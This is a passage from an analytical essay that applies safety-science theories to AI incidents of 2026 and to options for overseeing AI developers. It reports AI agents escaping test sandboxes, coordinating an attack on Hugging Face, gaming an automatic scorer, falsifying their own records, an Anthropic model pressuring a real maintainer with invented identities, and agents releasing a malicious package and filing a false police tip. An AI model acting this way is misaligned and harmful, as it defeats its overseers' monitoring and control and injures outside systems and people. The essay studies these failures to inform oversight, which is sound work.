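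Critics accept that reviews could be quicker but object to political control. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, has warned that a regulator under pressure from the White House may put industry's wishes ahead of safety, citing Fukushima as an example. A commissioner who can be fired for an unwelcome vote is less free to close a reactor, even if the law still allows it. Experts who leave are also hard to replace, particularly when developers are hiring the same people to design new reactors.

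A few years without an accident will not settle this. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, the country's roughly 94 commercial reactors would have a 78% chance of going ten years without a core melt. If weaker oversight doubled the risk, the chance would still be 60%.

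## Whether AI development resembles the systems these theories describe

Perrow, the Berkeley researchers and Downer developed their theories from reactors, aircraft carriers and airliners. Other researchers have since applied them to artificial intelligence, at first with few serious accidents to test them against. AI agents are models that can take many steps towards a goal, for example by running programs or using websites, without a person directing each one. In 2026 several companies disclosed that agents had broken into real computer systems during tests. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but some are documented well enough to show where the older theories fit.

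### Two readings of AI

Maas in 2018 and Bianchi and colleagues in 2023 applied Perrow's theory to AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites both in arguing that systems as complex as today's AI models will inevitably cause severe incidents over time. Checks before release may not prevent them all, because a model can turn out to have abilities nobody expected, and people use it in many different settings. Perrow's own claim was narrower. He expected normal accidents mainly in systems that were tightly coupled as well as complex, and he classed research firms as complex but loosely coupled.

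High reliability theory gives more reason for hope. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that where errors could be catastrophic, people and AI systems together must work as a high reliability organisation, and that where they can't, nobody should deploy the AI. His example was face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events. They found 234 people with outstanding warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms, more than ten for every correct match. Officers at a public event could check each alarm before acting, but an officer confronting someone who may be armed could not. Dietterich therefore doubted that any police force could use the technology safely in body cameras.

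*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) draws on earlier safety research to reconcile the two theories. An organisation may start out reliable, but its staff gradually depart from written procedures because shortcuts save effort and nothing goes wrong. When an emergency suddenly requires close coordination, they are unprepared, and a normal accident can follow.

Kroll and colleagues argue that famous disasters are usually not freak accidents, because people knew about the hazards and failed to act. They also reject the claim that AI is too novel for safety science to apply. They warn that a model's test scores measure only one component, while safety depends on the tools, people and incentives around it.

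### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to keep the agent off the internet and away from most other agents. It also left out many of the safeguards it builds into its products, so the tests would measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents escaped their sandboxes through a shared software service, which they also used as a message board. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

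The agents were mostly looking for clues to how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off cheating as honest solutions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents' efforts were pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get past.

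### Complexity and coupling

Perrow thought dangerous interactions were likely where equipment with separate jobs sits close together. The shared service fits that description well. OpenAI provided it so that agents could install software, but it also became a way for hundreds of agents to connect with each other and reach the internet. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, and that the agents combined several previously unknown flaws.

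Coupling was much looser than in Perrow's main example, Three Mile Island, where four things went wrong within thirteen seconds. More than two days passed between the agents' first message on the July board and their first break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests at any time and lost only some results.

But agents can move quickly. Within a few hours of that first message, more than 50 of them had exchanged over a thousand. A later episode on 20 September suggests that people may respond too slowly even when they know something is wrong. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI detected another escape within minutes but that the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened.

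OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It wants software to eventually shut down such runs automatically.

For now, a test of AI agents is complex but fairly loosely coupled, so Perrow's theory does not imply that escapes like the one in July are unavoidable. Stopping such a test is usually safe, which makes it more like a carrier's deck than a reactor in that important respect. Stopping the same agents could be dangerous if they were running a power grid.

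### Copies of one model

Two OpenAI models took part in the attack, and most of the activity came from one of them, an unreleased research model. A fault in a model is likely to appear in many of its copies, so hundreds of agents do not provide hundreds of independent judgements. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

Some of this happened because one agent persuaded another, rather than because they shared a fault. One agent noted in its recorded reasoning that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The copies also did not all behave alike. A few refused to take part, and some deleted or damaged material to stop others from transferring private data.

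The safeguards also had a common cause of failure. When OpenAI decided to test with reduced protection, it removed several layers at once, including the instructions that steer its products and the software that reviews risky actions. It also did not run the monitors that check agents' recorded reasoning. There is a case for removing the instructions and the review software, since they might hide what a model can do. Leaving out the monitors is harder to defend, because a monitor that only alerts staff need not hide anything.

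In a related intrusion that month, agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that they could read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such access might be able to interfere with monitoring as well as access controls. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that security controls must be independent of one another, which was also Landau's condition for useful duplication between agencies.

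Dietterich recommended combining diverse models so that no single model's error would be critical. How much this helps depends on how different the models are. Two models trained on much the same data may make the same errors.

### New models every few months

Downer thinks airliners became safe through decades of slowly changing designs, which AI companies don't have. OpenAI began the training runs for its new research models in May and June, and one of those models drove the attack in July.

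AI companies have many trials. OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If 30,000 runs of a model produced no escape, the 3/n rule would put the chance of an escape below 1 in 10,000 per run. A fleet of 400 reactors would take 75 years to reach 30,000 reactor-years. But copies of one model that can message each other are hardly independent trials, and much of the record loses its value when the company replaces the model.

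Replacing a model can also remove a fault. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act so destructively. That may be true, but there has been less time to observe what else the newer models might do.

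High reliability research may also be a poor fit for AI development. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an online essay based on about ten hours of reading, points out that carriers and hospitals repeat roughly the same work and soon learn of their mistakes, whereas feedback in AI research is much slower. It suggests the people who design new aircraft would be a better model than the crews who fly them.

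This is only partly true of testing, because a company can score an agent's work within hours or days. But a high score doesn't always mean the agent solved the problem, since an agent that cheats its way to the right answer can score just as well. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task.

### Agents that look for gaps

Perrow's valves stuck by accident. Among the earlier cases, the closest parallel to an AI system searching for a way around the safeguards is Sagan's guard, who uses his knowledge of the keys to help a thief.

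Backup barriers give less protection when many AI agents are searching for a way past them. If two independent barriers leave each agent a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, and a company runs 20,000 such agents, the chance that at least one escapes is about 86%. That agent may then be able to tell the others how it got out, as happened at OpenAI.

An agent that keeps trying also has more than one chance to get past security controls. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

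Training can make the searching worse. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and other shortcuts during one training run that contributed to the research model. Some received rewards after doing so, which can reinforce the habit. Levitt and March described a very similar process in organisations, where people repeat whatever came before a success. The agents received fast and plentiful feedback, but it sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour.

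Records of this behaviour are fairly recent. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 AI failures in a public database and found only two in which the AI could be seen as malicious. In one, a video game opponent exploited a bug, and in the other, rival bots edited Wikipedia.

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI risk as a disaster in itself and would examine the whole arrangement around the model. One of OpenAI's results supports them. When the company repeated such tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The setup therefore mattered a great deal, but this does not show that the models were harmless. Relying on instructions alone is also risky, because Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn Mythos 5 away from its attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

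### The warnings in May and June

OpenAI had signs of trouble for about six weeks before the attack. The table combines its own account with Sabin's report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
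| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4 to 8 July | Heavy use by agents brought down the shared service | Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and the tests resumed |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents set up a new board and attacked Hugging Face | The company did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July |

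The exact route the agents took was probably hard to foresee, but nobody needed to foresee it to recognise the danger. By the end of May, people inside the company had seen agents reach the internet from tests that were supposed to be offline. As with the relief valve at Davis-Besse, a specific warning existed but did not reach the people who needed it. Like an aircraft carrier's crew, the on-call staff in June also had a visible sign of danger and a safe way to stop. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on when staff must pass a concern upwards and who can halt a run. The July attack is therefore better evidence that the company was not working as a high reliability organisation than that it could not have done so.

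The decision of 27 June looks easier in hindsight than it was. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts the same staff received and how many came to nothing.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This incentive explanation resembles what the Columbia board found at NASA. However, the board had interviewed the workforce and studied the agency's schedules, while no court has yet tested Bonta's claims.

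KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK adds that the company had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Judging whether OpenAI neglected warnings requires knowing how many of the 80-plus incidents came before July.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its objection to being singled out is fair, but it is a poor defence against the charge that the attack was foreseeable, because it suggests that the labs already knew about the problem.

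The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI's published account says one of its own security alerts led to the discovery, and OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. Internal documents could settle this, and several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve them.

### What logs and reruns can settle

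Investigators of AI incidents have an advantage over those who study physical accidents, because they can read what an agent wrote before it acted and run the same model again. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. Investigators of Three Mile Island could not rerun the accident with one indicator light repaired to see whether the core would survive.

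OpenAI did something close to that. It applied its reasoning monitors to the July records and concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The result is encouraging but may overstate how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI tested the system it was using after the attack, and it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring during the investigation. An alert also helps only if the person who receives it stops the test, which did not happen in June.

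According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), the records also missed some of the activity, and the investigators used other AI agents to help read them. Some of the agents under investigation had worked on ways to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, apparently meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

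A more serious limit is that the outsiders, Wijk and colleagues, concentrated on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their work is therefore strong evidence on how the agents cooperated, but it provides little evidence on why staff did not act in June. The public's information about that comes mainly from the company's account and the allegations of a state that is suing it.

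Even complete logs would not show how likely a catastrophe is. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said in November 2026 that the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe was close to zero. Exame points out that this is a personal judgement and that measuring failures like July's does not give a rate for future disasters. High estimates are personal judgements too. As with the encounters over the Potomac, a count of near misses is of little use unless we know how likely the next one is to end badly.

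### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's cases look less like unforeseeable interactions. In one, an agent running on Mythos 5 encountered setup instructions that referred to software that did not exist. It published a malicious package on a public download site. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An engineer could have checked beforehand whether everything in the instructions existed and whether the test could affect the outside world. The setup was faulty and had no second barrier, which makes the case much closer to what Perrow called a component failure accident.

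In the other case, on 18 July, Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and went no further. This didn't require a hidden flaw, because a model that fills in forms on random websites will eventually reach one with serious consequences. The near miss was informative and did little harm, and Anthropic published its account in October.

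Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. A case at Google reportedly involved the same testing contractor. If the contractor gave both companies the same faulty setup, this was a common-cause failure across the industry, and a third company using that contractor would have been exposed to it too. But the contractor may have made two unrelated mistakes, or each company may have made its own.

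The shared contractor does not explain every incident. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and a contractor called Irregular were separate from its own. Public accounts of the Meta and Google cases lack the detail to show whether anyone had seen warnings beforehand, or whether the two companies' tests failed for the same reason.

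## What the evidence implies for bodies that oversee AI

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and AI companies replace their models every few months. Oversight bodies therefore cannot calculate a disaster rate from past cases, and they have little time to gather data on any one model. Most of the tools they use or propose come from older industries, where their past use gives some indication of how each is likely to fail.

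### Thresholds in place of frequencies

A capability threshold is an ability that a company or regulator names in advance, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Testers check each new model for that ability, and any model that has it needs stronger safeguards before use or release. Nobody has to estimate how often people will build such weapons. This addresses the learning problem, because the rule can take effect before the first disaster. It also helps with incentives, because people choose the threshold before they know which product it will delay.

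Setting a threshold still involves an unstated judgement about probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. On cost alone, the safeguard is worth having only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points, so whoever requires it has in effect judged that it does.

It is also hard to find a measure that regulators can check and that closely tracks the danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Regulators can check that figure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would rather base the rules on capabilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his proposal of 30 November 2026 to block the training or use of models that pass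 certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He suggests no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would set.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds a similar gap in proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. He asks whether the term would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. He doubts that a ban without an enforceable definition would prohibit anything in particular.

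An AI company that sets its own thresholds can also waive one that delays an important model, as NASA waived its launch restriction on the shuttle.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

According to the learning explanation, regulators lack experience. Reporting rules are meant to provide it. California's advanced AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published proposals to cut this to 48 hours and widen what companies must report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

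The wider scope probably matters more than the shorter deadline. SB 53 covers some cases where a model deceives its developer, but it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It therefore leaves out many of the most informative near misses.

People in aviation report more freely because NASA collects the reports and keeps their names from the regulator. Governments have been slower to offer AI developers anything similar. After OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, a government review recommended considering compulsory reporting with deadlines and exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses. The Australian government accepted the recommendations on 10 November and announced a plan for legislation the same day. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)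 notes that the plan does not address limits on how officials may use what companies tell them.

This problem is more acute in California because its attorney general sued OpenAI two days before Newsom asked for fuller reports. A company's lawyers will now read every draft report as possible evidence. The state could send reports to a separate body and bar prosecutors from using them, though prosecutors could still pursue the conduct itself with other evidence. This would protect honest reporting but somewhat weaken accountability.

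Someone with the power to act on reports must also be required to answer them. Air traffic controllers had identified the dangerous spot over the Potomac years before the collision, but nobody with power over the route had to reply to them.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An independent audit addresses the problem of incentives because the person checking the company's claims has no product to launch. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

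An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Tam reports in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. If a company introduces a new leading model every three months, an annual audit will describe the current one for at most a quarter of the year. Annual audits are better suited to things that change slowly, such as who may stop a test and whether staff feel able to raise concerns. For what changes faster, Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring, with extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents.

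Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside each leading company with much the same access as an employee. Bank supervisors already work in a similar way. These evaluators could notice a change on the day it happened, but working alongside a company's staff may also lead them to adopt the company's assumptions.

In older industries, the overseers that worked best did not depend on the schedule or revenue of the operation they checked. AI auditors do not yet have that independence. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, who works for the non-profit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Newsom's proposals would have the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Auditors assigned by the state would have less reason to worry that a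 harsh report would lose them the next contract.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument, which puts the burden of proof on those who claim the system is safe, as the Columbia board thought it should be. A good case also lists its assumptions, which gives outsiders a chance to find the kind of false belief Downer describes.

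Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that AI developers need such cases because they have to show that something will not happen. Aviation engineers can set numerical targets for catastrophic failures because they have accident records and parts that fail in well-defined ways. AI developers have neither. Because people can give a general-purpose model an unlimited variety of tasks, no finite set of tests can establish its failure rate. A model may also behave better during testing. Navaie proposes instead that evidence for a claim be stronger when failure would be more severe or harder to reverse.

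Independent checking is rare in the research these cases would rely on. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found that nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties but none cited an independent check of its central claim. One person coded all ten papers, so the result is only suggestive.

Military aviation shows how a safety case can go wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. They had treated the work as paperwork, and the result was much like the plans Clarke calls fantasy documents.

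A safety case is more useful if it includes, in advance, what would prove it wrong. A case for OpenAI's tests in 2026 would have relied on the claim that agents could not reach the internet. By the end of May, staff had seen agents reach it. Under a rule that a false assumption cancels the case, the tests would have had to stop until someone wrote a better case.

### Power to stop a model

A power to halt training or release is the instrument that best fits Perrow's theory, because officials can use it against a danger nobody foresaw. California has no such emergency power at present. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how Newsom's version would work:

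- Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model.
- Their order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court.
- They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift it once the immediate danger had passed.
- The state's emergency services office would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance.

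In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

This power would not have stopped the July attack. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until a week after the attack ended, so officials could not have known which company to order to stop. The people best placed to act were the staff on call in June. Software or someone on the spot has to stop a fast-moving incident. A state order is better suited to a danger that lasts for days, or to a company that refuses to act.

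Officials may also hesitate to use such a power, as the regulators did before Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block a model after compulsory testing is closer to the Navy's certification of submarines, because regulators could refuse a model as a normal result of a test, without proof that a catastrophe was imminent.

Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), no order can recall the model, because anyone may have copied the weights. Oversight bodies can therefore usefully stop such a release only beforehand. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

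### Rehearsing an emergency

Newsom's proposals would also require developers of large systems to show that they can shut down their models. A demonstration in calm conditions would test whether the shutdown mechanism works, but not how people decide to use it. Research on high-reliability organisations suggests practising the whole response, as aircraft carrier crews do. A realistic exercise might begin at night with an ambiguous alert about AI agents that several hospitals rely on, and require a named official to decide within half an hour whether to shut the agents down.

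Exercise Cygnus was based on the same assumption as Britain's pandemic plan, and officials left much of the follow-up work unfinished. People outside the planning team should therefore write some of the scenarios, and someone should be responsible for fixing each fault an exercise reveals by a set deadline.

### Liability and insurance

Legal liability is the simplest remedy for the incentive problem because it makes companies pay for harm they cause to others. Amodei wants any new regulation to leave liability in place. But a company, like the owner of the gas depot, cannot pay out more than it is worth.

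Insurance can cover more of the loss, but insurers have trouble setting a price without a loss record. Suppose ten companies have each run advanced models for three years without a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, those 30 company-years mean the yearly chance of one could still be as high as about 10% per company. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, each company's expected yearly loss could be anything from almost nothing to about $1 billion.

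Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly, and to require the leading developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. Even an insurer that cannot calculate a fair premium can inspect its customers and charge the careless ones more. American nuclear operators already pay higher premiums when their peers grade them poorly.

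### Who has authority now

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Body | What it can do | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Since August 2026, demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
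| California | Require published safety frameworks and incident reports; sue companies | No emergency power, though a court can grant an injunction |
| New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | Similar requirements, plus annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | No emergency power like the one California proposes |
| White House task force | Coordinate federal policy and write a report | None stated |
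| Federal Trade Commission | Investigate companies and take them to court over unfair or deceptive practices | Only through an agreement or legal proceedings |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models with the developers' consent | None |

Federal authority in the United States is the weakest part of the oversight described here. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. President Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that nothing published so far gives this task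 force a role in enforcing the accord. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force, which exists partly to keep America ahead in AI. Japan's nuclear regulator and the American offshore regulator had similar conflicts of interest before the disasters in their industries. Ferguson may well keep the two jobs apart, but holding both makes that harder.

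Some of the overlap is useful. If several governments receive incident reports, one may notice what another missed or what a company left out. But the benefit is smaller than the number of governments suggests. SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois laws (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*), and all three states rely heavily on information from the companies. They could therefore share a blind spot, as the four British governments did with influenza. The UK institute adds more because it can test models itself. However, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it early access to models or a response when it disagrees with a company.

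It is much less clear who would decide in an emergency. Suppose that one Saturday night, agents running on an unreleased model in California start breaking into hospital computers in Britain and Germany. The company can stop them, but its managers are not yet sure the agents are theirs. The European Commission has powers over models on the European market, but these may not cover an unreleased one. California's lawyers could ask a judge for an injunction. The UK institute or the White House could telephone the company. Each body could reasonably think another was better placed to act, and no law names one official who must decide.

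This may change soon. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Australia plans a regulator that can impose large penalties. In Congress, the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Trump has ruled out federal regulation. Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat's vote, a bill would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin, who favours strong rules, thinks incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract that many.

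### Pauses in a race

Developers can also voluntarily pause development, but competition makes this harder. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable defence of the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may build the same thing. But a commitment with this condition gives the least protection when the race is closest, and the race is usually close. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei himself wrote in November that leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

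OpenAI's pauses fit the learning explanation, since each followed an event that nobody at the company could ignore. On 18 August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It paused again in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

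On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Three days later, Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, explained that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from it. An agreement is also easy to break if nobody can check it. INPO's members could at least send inspectors into one another's nuclear plants.

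Anthropic's latest delay is more surprising because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research continues, and that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. This is evidence that a company can slow down without a new incident of its own, though the summer's incidents were still recent.

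*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make later models more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may have chosen the shorter period partly because it is an experiment, but the difference also gives a rough idea of how much longer a company might be willing to wait if its rivals had to wait too.

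Some critics think even the longer wait would not address the main problem. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing itself, and that its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei replies that a successful company can push others to copy its good practices. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

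### The case against heavier oversight

Legislators, like NASA after Columbia, may prepare for a repeat of the last accident. The accord's promise about hacking and California's proposed shutdown power both followed a summer in which AI agents escaped, and the first AI catastrophe may look quite different. This criticism only partly applies to the current proposals, because Amodei called for compulsory testing in June, before the July attack, and his list included biological weapons and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

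Ziosi describes the wider problem as a dilemma in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 tries to avoid both by letting companies design their own precautions, requiring them to disclose what they do, and using the evidence to write better rules later. This is a sensible way to learn about small failures. But the law had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a state still collecting evidence has little protection against a failure that happens before it has written those better rules.

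Extra layers of oversight are another risk. Newsom's proposals include state standards, licensed auditors, a new surcharge on audit fees and a role for the emergency services office. Brundage and colleagues would add a body to audit the auditors. Each has a purpose, but together they could resemble Britain's pandemic planning, with the same few experts writing reports for all the bodies involved. Several bodies can usefully oversee the same company as long as its engineers can send one report to all of them and know whose orders to follow.

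Lorica would mostly rely on existing laws for each industry. A medical regulator, for example, would deal with medical AI. This avoids creating new bodies and uses people who know the setting where the AI is used. It works less well for dangers that arise before a model is released. The research model behind most of the July attack was not yet a medical or financial product, and no industry's regulator was responsible for it.

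Delay also has drawbacks. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and the administration argues that heavy regulation would help China. Amodei shares some of this worry, so he opposes stopping development altogether and supports limits on chip exports.

The economic cost could be large as well. The British committee cites estimates that AI could raise the country's yearly output by up to a further £38 billion each year, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. A rule that delayed all of this growth by six weeks would keep yearly output about £4.4 billion lower than it would otherwise have been, for as long as the gains kept growing. This is close to a worst case, because it uses the highest estimate and because holding back one new model would not stop businesses from adopting existing ones. The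 committee also expects people to adopt AI more slowly if they do not trust it, so a serious accident could cause a longer delay than the rule would.
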